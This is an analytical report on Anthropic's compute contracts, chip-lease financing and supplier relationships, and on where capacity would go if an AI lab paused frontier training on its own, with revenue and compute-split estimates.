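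The first contract covered capacity at both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic then signed more deals, the latest in October. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX finishes delivery, which should happen in December. The $120.5 billion in the table is based on the deals running their full length into 2029, but either company can end them at short notice starting in early 2027.

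This capacity came quickly and seems to have been expensive. Anthropic told investors that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. It didn't say which suppliers it paid, but the first SpaceX contract comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, so SpaceX probably received most of the money.

At $16 million per megawatt a year, $3.1 billion a month would buy about 2,300 MW, more than twice the reported minimum for both Colossus sites. Anthropic is paying a large premium, SpaceX is adding a lot of chips, or both. The size of the payments is therefore not a reliable measure of Anthropic's share of the clusters.

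### Smaller and later suppliers

Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, and their recent deals are for Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia systems after Blackwell. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's payments to Nscale would be about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so Nscale will have to build or lease most of the capacity it has promised.

Akamai is better known for delivering web content. Its contract became public because Akamai reported it to US regulators; Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the company. Anthropic may have other suppliers that the prospectus doesn't name. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and counted 18 relationships, including investments. Each side had named the other in only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. The CoreWeave contract appeared only in CoreWeave's press releases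 and an investor presentation, not in either company's formal filings.

Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra in Norway, according to Park on the news site Forkast. That is about $12.5 million per megawatt a year, in the same range as the price 22V Research reports for Nscale and Lambda.

AMD has agreed to supply up to 2 GW of its MI450 chips from 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. The table omits AMD for the same reason it omits OpenAI's chip suppliers.

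Anthropic has even sought data center capacity from Meta, which trains competing models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) covered the talks in July, but it isn't clear whether a deal followed.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic has a program called Anthropic Direct, which is meant to help it depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Anthropic rents almost everything in the program's data centers, although the press has described them as Anthropic's own. Partners find the site, secure the power, and build and run the data center. Anthropic leases the chips separately and has them installed there.

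Anthropic buys little outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Under the program, Anthropic commits to the building first, because power and construction take longest, and chooses the chips later, so it can use whichever are best when the building is ready. A cloud contract combines these two decisions. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia chips and AMD chips, so it has some choice, although a building designed for one kind of rack may need changes to take another.

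Anthropic says that its first Direct site began operating in 2026. The program must have begun before September 30, the approximate start date Forlini gives for its contracts, because Anthropic's financing agreement with Broadcom for the chip lease took effect on March 31 and the first racks were arriving by August.

The main partner is Fluidstack, a cloud company that develops and runs data centers for Anthropic. Fluidstack rents space at five sites from project companies that own the buildings. Epoch AI traced the projects' size and debt. The locations come from Augment's list of states, combined with what is known about each project.

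| Site | State | Developer | IT power | Construction debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Indiana (inferred) | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

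The sites total 1,428 MW, so they have room for the first batch of leased TPUs and perhaps some of the next.

TeraWulf develops the Lake Mariner site, and its project companies own the buildings. Fluidstack rents each building for ten years once it is finished and can extend the lease twice, by five years each time. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the machines. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease.

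Google gives this kind of support because it helps sell TPUs. Dina (2026) reported in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that by July 2026 Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Google therefore financially backs clusters where it owns neither the chips nor the building.

More sites are on the way. Cape Fear Advisors lists a 20-year lease of about 401 MW from TeraWulf in Kentucky. In August, Anthropic helped set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds managed by the Australian financial group Macquarie will own Theseus together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and these investors will provide most of the equity for each project (Macquarie, 2026). The announcement covers only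 the buildings, so someone else will presumably finance the chips.

The TPU leases run for five years, the leases on the Lake Mariner buildings for at least ten, and some of the power and data-center agreements for 20. A 20-year agreement lasts as long as four TPU leases, so Anthropic is committing to these sites long before it knows what hardware it will run there. Some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has agreed to pay whatever the fuel costs.

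### How the TPU lease works

Chips cost far more than the buildings around them. The first batch of leased TPUs, a little over 1 GW, carries $34.5 billion of debt, or about $30 million per megawatt, compared with about $11 million per megawatt for the five Fluidstack sites. Anthropic could not easily have bought the chips outright, because its annual revenue was still far below their price when the two sides were arranging the deal.

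Instead, a company called AI XPV Platform owns them. It is a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, meaning a company that exists for one transaction. Quartz (2026) reported that Atlas SP Partners, a unit of the investment firm Apollo, set it up. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to lease the TPU racks for five years. At this point it has neither title to them nor the use of them.
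2. Investors commit to lend the SPV up to $34.5 billion. According to Apollo (2026), funds that it manages led the deal, together with the investment firm Blackstone and several banks. Other investors took about half of the debt.
3. As each group of racks becomes ready, the SPV draws part of the loan and buys them. There are about 16 such stages, spread over a little more than a year. Title passes to the SPV, and the lenders get a claim on the racks as collateral.
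4. Fluidstack's sites receive the racks, which Apollo expected to start in mid-2026. The SPV still owns them, although they now sit in a building that belongs to a project company. Anthropic gets the right to use them.
5. Anthropic pays rent, and the SPV uses it to pay interest and repay the loan. This reduces the debt but gives Anthropic no title.
6. After five years the lease ends and the SPV still owns the racks. It is unclear whether Anthropic can then buy them or extend the lease.

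If Anthropic defaults, the racks can change hands earlier. Broadcom has promised to help repay most of the lenders, and it can take over the lease or arrange a sale.

Lenders split the debt into three parts, which are repaid in order. Broadcom supports the first two, of $6 billion and $24 billion. The last part, of $4.5 billion, lacks that support and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the $24 billion part. Investors' willingness to fund it suggests that an SPV can raise some money on Anthropic's promise and the chips alone, but most of the deal depended on Broadcom.

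The sources disagree about who leases the racks to Anthropic. Epoch AI says the SPV does, but in the contracts that Rijo examined, an Anthropic subsidiary owes its quarterly lease fees to Broadcom. The Broadcom agreement took effect in March and Apollo announced the SPV's financing in June, so Broadcom may have signed the lease first and then passed some or all of it to the SPV. Broadcom could also be renting the racks from the SPV and leasing them to Anthropic. The difference affects control of the chips mainly in a default.

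Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in debt notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the amount owed, and they can convert into Anthropic shares. They could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic owes under its five-year TPU lease, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The SPV's lenders need cash, so Broadcom would presumably have to supply it for any rent it accepts in notes.

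A second deal already uses the same structure at nearly twice the size. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (October 2026) describes a new SPV that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. At the first deal's cost per megawatt, $63 billion would pay for around 2 GW, a little over half of the 3.5 GW due under the April agreement. Newer chips may cost more, which would reduce that capacity.

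### What Anthropic gains by leasing the chips

Google owns the chips that Anthropic uses on Google Cloud, but it also competes with Anthropic and could use those chips for Gemini. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how it uses their machines.

The SPV is a much more passive owner. It has no models to train and no other customers, and its lenders want only rent from the racks. As long as Anthropic pays, the SPV has little reason to interfere. Anthropic also gets a whole site to itself and can decide when to change the hardware.

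Other companies can still limit Anthropic's access to compute. Fluidstack's staff run the machines, so they could disconnect Anthropic, like Runwell in the invented example. Anthropic also depends on Google to design each new generation of TPUs and on Broadcom to deliver them. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest, and that Broadcom's pricing decisions could limit how much compute Anthropic can get.

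Leasing gives Anthropic almost all of an owner's control over daily use of the racks. The biggest difference from ownership is that Anthropic would have very little protection if it ran short of money. The racks belong to the SPV, so Anthropic couldn't sell them or borrow against them. Certain defaults could also make much of the remaining rent due at once, while limiting Anthropic's use of the $42 billion in notes that might have paid it.

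Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns jobs to different chips and clouds, so it can move some work if one supplier raises prices or withdraws, no matter who owns the chips. This ability is hard to copy because Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips need different code. Anthropic still can't replace a large supplier quickly, because the other clusters are already busy.

### The suppliers' shares in Anthropic

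Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own part of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but each company can waive its own limit.

Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that were supposed to turn into shares. The limits have prevented this, because the conversion would have taken Amazon above 12%.

The suppliers' stakes in Anthropic carry almost no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's "strategic business partners" mostly hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. The founders' special class carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. A supplier could therefore influence Anthropic's decisions more by threatening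 to withhold chips than through its shares.

Amazon and Google can also invest more in Anthropic. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their contracts. Google offers up to $20 billion through 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in Anthropic's agreements with other compute suppliers. Anthropic might receive less of this money if it slowed its expansion.

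However, a supplier with a large stake in a customer has a reason not to harm it. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and loans at $238.7 billion in its latest quarterly accounts, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon over ten years. If Amazon cut Anthropic off to help its own models, it could easily lose more on the investment than it gained.

### Which clusters train Claude

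The evidence that Anthropic trains on a supplier's clusters is strongest for Amazon, which Anthropic calls its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Anthropic said this in the April announcement of its big TPU deal with Google and Broadcom, so the new deal evidently hadn't displaced Amazon. The same sentence mentions Project Rainier, which makes Rainier the most likely place for large training runs. Anthropic didn't say which models have trained there or how much of the cluster they used.

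Anthropic also trains Claude outside Amazon. It says that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) lists training among the uses of the first batch of leased TPUs. The law firm represented Apollo on the deal, so it knew the contracts, but its announcement is weak evidence of how the chips are used each day. Anthropic expects the TPUs arriving from 2027 to power its frontier models and meet customer demand.

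Anthropic appears to have used Colossus for inference at first. When the SpaceX deal began in May, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote in a post quoted by Techopedia that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". Anthropic announced higher usage limits for customers alongside the deal, which also suggests that the compute was for inference. There is no comparable evidence for Azure or the smaller suppliers.

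A halt in training would therefore probably free more capacity at Amazon than at SpaceX. This is less certain than it was in May, because Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX have more than doubled since then, and Anthropic could be using some of the newer capacity for training.

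## Four views on where capacity freed by a pause would go

If Anthropic stopped training tomorrow, Amazon's chips in Indiana would still have power, and Anthropic would still owe money for them. The capacity could stay with Anthropic, go to Amazon's own AI team or another tenant, or sit idle.

Most public argument about whether a lab should pause on its own is about who would lead the field afterward. Hardly anyone has examined what the freed chips would be used for. Lotz reports why OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in autumn 2026, but not what they ran on the chips in the meantime. The case for some of the views below therefore relies on companies' general statements about computing capacity.

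### The argument over stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander started the latest round of this argument in autumn 2026 with a post called *Against SURA*. He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the position that a worried lab should stop at once, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's reasoning before attacking it. Alexander's argument is that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, a good outcome depends on careful labs being ahead, so a careful lab that stops alone gives up the position it would need later.

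*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes a similar case in economic terms. Precautions take time and money, which a lab can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take bigger risks.

Anthropic has made a similar argument. Its *When AI builds itself* says one lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that a real slowdown needs. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as confirming that Anthropic would not pace the frontier by itself. About a month later, Anthropic postponed its next training run anyway, though only by weeks.

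An article in Lawfare describes a trap in which each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and therefore conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

Alexander's critics reply that there are better ways for a lab to stop alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If nobody followed, the lab would start training again, having lost some time but still able to rejoin the race. Irving also doubts that a promise to stop if others stop is any easier to get from a company than a unilateral pause. To keep that promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do.

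Mowshowitz grants that extreme versions of a unilateral stop could do harm, but expects reasonable ones to help on balance, even if the world never agrees on a pause. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects the idea that careful labs should race. He argues that racing ahead to be careful later is, in practice, the same plan as racing for dominance.

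In most of these arguments, rivals gain the lead, which they could do by continuing to work with the chips they already have. Getting the paused lab's chips as well would be a separate advantage, and simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter.

Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of its closest rival, both advance at the same speed, and the leader then pauses. If the rival gets none of the leader's chips, it catches up after three months, and from then on the leading edge of AI stays three months behind where it would have been without the pause. If the rival gets enough of the chips to advance 1.5 times as fast, it catches up after two months. After six months the leading edge is where it would have been without the pause, and from then on it is more advanced than it would have been.

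A rival could conceivably get that many chips. At the end of 2025, adding all of OpenAI's research and development compute to Google DeepMind's would have increased Google DeepMind's compute by about 55%. But progress also depends on researchers and ideas, so 55% more compute would probably speed up progress by less than 55%.

The size of the lead also matters. CA23 (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for a pause. But a pause can cause a delay longer than the lead, because trailing developers copy the leaders. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese developers about four to eight months behind the US, but estimates that they would need around a year to catch up if US labs halted. Much of their progress comes from American algorithms and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

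### The lab keeps it

The case for this view starts with a shortage of compute. In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors the memo in which it estimated Anthropic's capacity, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, an article in the newsletter Key Context, reports that the memo argued that "compute is now a product constraint" and that a lab without enough of it would eventually struggle to serve its customers and improve its products. The memo was a sales pitch, since OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and wanted investors to value that. But the article also observes that Claude often went down at the time because demand was too high.

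If customers are waiting, a lab could quickly bring in a lot of money by moving chips from training to serving. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Some of that compute was presumably for training, which brings in no immediate revenue, so each dollar spent on compute to serve customers must have brought in more than two dollars.

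This is also the view argued most clearly with a pause in mind. The AI Futures Project asks what labs would do with their "freed-up compute" if the government slowed them down, and gives two main answers: earn revenue by serving existing models, or do safety research. One of its proposals would require a lab to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to discourage cheating, because a lab that used its safety compute for capabilities research would have to share the results with its competitors.

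Irving's plan is the closest guide to where capacity would go if one lab paused alone. Irving writes about moving people to alignment and product work, but they would need chips there too, so much of the compute would presumably move with them.

Safety research might be able to use that much compute, because AI agents now do some of the work, which makes it easier to run many projects at once. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, so $100 million would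 pay for more than 5,000 projects of that size. People would still have to choose the problems and decide how to score the answers, as they did in this project, and they might run out of good problems before they had used all the chips.

If the lab keeps all its compute, pausing alone delays the frontier by roughly the length of its lead, since its rivals get no extra chips and continue at their old speed. How much the lab itself slows down depends on what it counts as pausing. If it stops only its biggest training runs, it can use the chips for experiments that improve the next model, and it may have made up much of the lost ground by the time it resumes. The AI Futures Project warns that even if a lab were allowed only to serve models, it could generate training data for later use, and its staff could keep making models cheaper to run.

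### The owner's AI team takes it

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all develop AI models that compete with those of their tenants. Nobody seems to have argued that these companies would use a tenant's pause to take its compute, but Anthropic gave grounds for the argument when it warned in its prospectus that cloud suppliers could put their own needs first. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, identified a similar risk at SpaceX, where either side could end the original contract on 90 days' notice.

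A chip owner's own AI team would be the easiest new user to find. The chips are already running in the owner's building, and the owner doesn't have to check anyone's credit or negotiate a price. The team may also know the hardware well. Google DeepMind trains on TPUs, so it would need little new software to use any that Anthropic gave up.

The owner might not need to take back any chips. Much of the capacity the labs have signed for doesn't exist yet, and Amazon's deal with Anthropic is for "up to" 5 GW. If a paused lab stopped pressing for its next delivery, the owner could give those chips to its own team. To outsiders, this would look like a small change in a construction schedule.

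The owner would also have a strong motive, because a rival's pause gives a lab that has fallen behind a rare chance to catch up, and more chips would help most at that moment. A company that owns a large share of its tenant, as Amazon does, has more to lose from this than SpaceX does.

A tenant that planned to resume training would have a financial reason to resist giving up its capacity. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reworked software and slower service. It made that estimate before Anthropic signed larger deals with SpaceX.

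This can't happen on clusters owned by companies without a frontier lab, such as Oracle, CoreWeave and AI XPV Platform. The clusters where it could happen are mainly Microsoft's for OpenAI, and Amazon's, Google's and SpaceX's for Anthropic.

If the owner's team got the compute, a pause by one lab would mostly change who is at the front. This is how a pause could speed up the leading edge in the arithmetic above. The size of the effect would depend on how close behind the team already was. Google DeepMind could take the lead with the extra chips, while a weaker team might use them for months and still be behind the lab that had paused.

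A US law against frontier training would also bind the compute owners' teams, so they couldn't use the freed capacity to train frontier models. They might still do so if the leading labs halted voluntarily, since Microsoft's and Amazon's teams could stay outside the agreement.

### Other tenants rent it

Most of these owners make money by renting out chips, and in 2026 they had no trouble finding customers. If a lab gave up a gigawatt of capacity, many other companies would want it. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models, was handling about 15 times as much AI text as a year earlier, according to the Key Context article. Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive".

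Here too, the argument about a pause is mostly missing. Forum discussions of a pause in a single country have mentioned in passing the suspicion that hardware would move almost freely to wherever companies were still building, but this was about movement between countries rather than labs.

SpaceX is the best example in favor of this view. Its own frontier lab was behind, but instead of using all its chips to catch up, it rented Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, and part of Colossus II. However, SpaceX was planning a big expansion of Colossus II at the same time, so it may have expected to have enough chips for both Anthropic and its own lab.

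The capacity could reach a new tenant if the owner bought back the rest of the contract, if the lab sublet the chips under a contract that allowed it, or if a contract with a short notice period ended. In each case the lab would stop paying for chips it didn't need, and the owner could charge the new tenant the higher market price. Everyone involved could benefit, so this view appeals to anyone who thinks about the question like an economist.

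The effect of a lone pause depends heavily on who rents the freed chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave all supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paused lab's closest rival may already have a contract with the same owner that it can enlarge. If that rival rents the chips for training, the effect on the leading edge is the same as when the owner's team takes them. But most AI compute is used for work other than frontier training, such as running open-weight models (which anyone can download), generating video, designing drugs and choosing ads. If companies doing that work rent the chips, total frontier training falls and the lone pause slows the leading edge, just as it would if the lab had kept them.

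The high price of compute may itself be a reason for caution, because the labs that would be pausing are part of the queue of customers that this view relies on. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of the shortage. If one of them stopped growing, supply would loosen, and if both stopped, owners might have to cut prices to fill their data centers.

### It sits idle

The chips might sit idle during a short pause, because somebody would have to act for them to go to anyone else, and perhaps nobody would. Most people in the industry probably think this is the least likely outcome, since idle chips are very expensive and earn nothing.

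Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers for years while its own customers can leave whenever they like. A lab that has already paid for its chips neither saves money nor loses any more by leaving them idle. As with the invented Novalab, no one else may use them unless the contract allows it. Even then, the lab may not want to share them. If it stopped training to improve its security, it would be wary of letting outsiders onto its machines.

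The lab would also need to keep a large cluster at hand, because Irving's plan works only if competitors believe that the lab can resume training quickly should they refuse to follow. Anthropic's delay is for at least six weeks, which leaves little time to find another tenant, move them in and move them out. At 22V Research's price of about $16 million per megawatt a year, leaving 100 MW idle for six weeks would cost a lab about $185 million. Anthropic could afford that, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand when it published its prospectus, almost twice what it owes on its purchases and leases in the year from September 30.

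A longer pause could leave more chips idle. If competitors kept releasing better models, the lab would start to lose customers and would need fewer chips for serving as well as for training. So a lab might keep all its compute busy in the first month of a pause and have far too much of it by the end of the year. If several labs paused together, customers would have fewer alternatives and would leave more slowly.

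The simplest pause the AI Futures Project proposes is a law requiring labs to use all their compute for outside customers and to leave idle whatever they can't use that way. If an international pause began without preparation, each country might temporarily shut down most of its AI chips because nobody could yet check what the others were running. No one appears to have argued that chips would sit idle if one lab stopped alone.

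Leaving chips idle would slow the leading edge about as much as using them for serving, since rivals wouldn't get them in either case. The danger comes when the pause ends, because although a lab can't save up unused computing time, its suppliers would have kept delivering new chips. If the lab's capacity grew as fast as the world's, it would have about 15% more after six weeks and more than three times as much after a year. The AI Futures Project calls such idle compute "dry tinder", because AI could advance extremely fast if an agreement collapsed and everyone began training again at once. It worries about this mostly for international agreements, which could last for years.

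### Where the views part

More than one of these views could be right at once. OpenAI might keep its chips at Abilene while Microsoft used some of the chips in Atlanta, and a cluster could sit idle for a month before anyone else rented it. The most likely outcome for a given cluster depends on four questions.

1. **Does a pause free anything?** If customers and experiments can use all the chips that a training run would have used, the lab keeps them and nobody else gets a chance. If they can't, the lab has to decide whether to let some go.
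2. **What do the contracts allow?** A lab that owes the same amount whether or not it uses the chips has less reason to give them up, especially if it can't sublet them. Short notice periods make it easier for the capacity to leave, and so would a clause that let the owner use whatever the lab didn't.
3. **Whom do owners favor?** Once an owner has chips to spare, it can give them to its own researchers or collect rent from another company. The SpaceX deal is an example of an owner choosing rent, but the owner's tenant was a lab at full speed, and a paused one might change the calculation.
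4. **How readily can a cluster change hands?** A new user may need different software, a different network or months of preparation. If switching takes longer than the pause, the chips stay with the lab or sit idle, even if the contract would let them go and someone else wants them.

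## Whether a pause would free any capacity

How much compute a pause would free depends on the share that goes to training and research, and on how much more the lab could use for serving. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither figure, but their spending narrows the range.

### How the labs split their compute

The best figures are for 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly that year between serving users and research and development, which had taken a larger share in 2024.

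For Anthropic, Epoch AI used reporting from The Information. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch takes to be all its research and development compute. Anthropic also expected a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which puts the cost of serving customers at $2.7 billion. Training and research took about 60% of the combined $6.8 billion. The true share could be a little higher, because the cost of serving customers may include things other than compute.

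Nobody seems to have published a similar split for 2026, but Anthropic's accounts show that serving now costs less relative to revenue. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, serving would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure. If serving cost 20 cents per dollar, training and research took about 66% of the compute. At 35 cents they took 40%, and at 50 cents they took 14%.

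Two trends in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* make the 2026 split harder to guess. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a lab can serve more customers with the same chips. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has also been doubling about every month recently. Running those agents counts as inference, but they are doing research work that could continue through a halt in training.

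The AI Futures Project wants labs to publish audited breakdowns of their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the format with a hypothetical lab that uses 64% of its compute for research to make models more capable and 19% for serving, and leaves 7% idle.

### Whether customers want more

OpenAI told investors in April that compute was limiting its products and that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030, about 16 times what it had at the end of 2025. It also referred them to an analysis by the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had raised the possibility that Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it was short of capacity. Quartz reported that Anthropic, when asked for comment, pointed to a statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, that its new deal with Google and Broadcom was meant "to keep pace with this unprecedented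 growth". Both companies had reasons to tell investors that demand was enormous, so what they bought is better evidence than what they said.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, and just over half of that, $5.0 billion, went to expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that compute spending rose 77% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, and gave the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the two main reasons.

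SpaceX's accounts suggest that it supplied nearly all of this short-term compute. Its largest customer, which it calls Customer B, paid it $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that neither company states this in its filing.

Anthropic says it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand", which suggests it needed the chips to serve customers. But a lab can also rent chips for serving to keep its other clusters training. The purchase is strong evidence that Anthropic was short of compute overall, but weaker evidence that its customers alone could have used all its compute.

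It also means that Anthropic had already met some of the demand. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second, even though Anthropic had much more compute by then. Mowshowitz thinks its models had a weak period compared with OpenAI's. So by autumn, weaker demand may have limited Anthropic's sales more than a lack of chips did.

### How much a lab would give up

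Let C be a lab's total compute, s the share it uses for training and research, and u the additional compute it could use to serve customers. If the lab stops all training and research, it frees sC. It uses u of that to serve customers and can give up the remaining sC − u. If u is larger than sC, it has none to give up.

The table applies this to Anthropic's third quarter, when C was $9.9 billion. The last column assumes that Anthropic could use another $2 billion of compute for customers. At a serving cost of 35 cents per dollar of revenue, that would support about $5.7 billion of extra revenue, slightly more than Anthropic added that quarter.

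| Share for training and research (s) | Given up if serving needs no more | Given up if serving takes $2 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 40% | $3.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 60% | $5.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 70% | $6.9 billion | $4.9 billion |

With s at 40%, Anthropic would have at most $3.9 billion of compute to give up, less than the $5.0 billion it was buying on short-term commitments. It could therefore cut only short-term compute and keep every cluster that had been training Claude. For example, Amazon's chips in Indiana could take over customers' requests from SpaceX's chips near Memphis, letting Anthropic drop some of the SpaceX capacity. This would save more per chip, because the short-term compute is the most expensive.

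Anthropic already plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased sites open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX charges the most and is the only named supplier whose contracts either side can end on 90 days' notice. A pause would speed up this replacement, but a six-week pause would end before the notice period did.

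A halt to training on Amazon's clusters could release capacity at SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab and could use the chips to train Grok. Looking only at the clusters where Claude trains would therefore misidentify the competitor that benefits.

Short-term compute costs more than long-term compute, so dropping it would remove less capacity than its share of spending suggests. If it costs 1.5 times as much, the $5.0 billion buys only as much computing power as $3.3 billion would on a long contract, or about 41% of Anthropic's total. If it costs twice as much, the share is 34%. If training and research use 40% of the computing power, dropping all the short-term compute would just offset the capacity freed by a pause in the first case and fall short in the second. Anthropic hasn't published the price difference, so we can't rule out that it would also have to leave some long-term capacity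 unused.

OpenAI may have much less capacity it could easily drop, because it rents mostly on long-term contracts. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. If half still goes to research and development, stopping that work would free more than $6 billion worth of compute a quarter. Any surplus would probably be in clusters that OpenAI must keep paying for.

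But OpenAI also has around a billion users. It could give them higher usage limits or a more capable model, even if that brought in little money, since it would owe most of the cost of the chips anyway. So u depends on how little revenue a lab will accept for its spare compute, as well as on how many customers are waiting.

### If customers leave

If a pause lasted long enough for customers to leave, u in the formula would become negative, and the lab could also give up some of its serving capacity.

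With s at 40%, serving takes $5.9 billion of Anthropic's quarterly compute. If customers' use fell by 18%, the total freed would reach $5.0 billion, equal to all of the short-term compute. If customers' use fell by half, the total would reach $6.9 billion, and Anthropic would need to find a use for some of its long-term capacity.

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that stopped training could therefore have the second- or third-best models within a quarter or two. But Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter, during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch. This suggests that customers don't leave immediately, though they would be much more likely to leave if a lab went a year without a new model.

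A lab might also hold back models it has already finished. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic would then have older models to sell just as more chips became available to serve them.

### How far the labs would go alone

The sums above assume that a lab stops all its training and research, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed. The sums are therefore closer to an upper limit for a pause in which customers stay.

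Anthropic has supported slowing down, but mostly as a step for the whole industry. In June it argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and said that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they were legally difficult.

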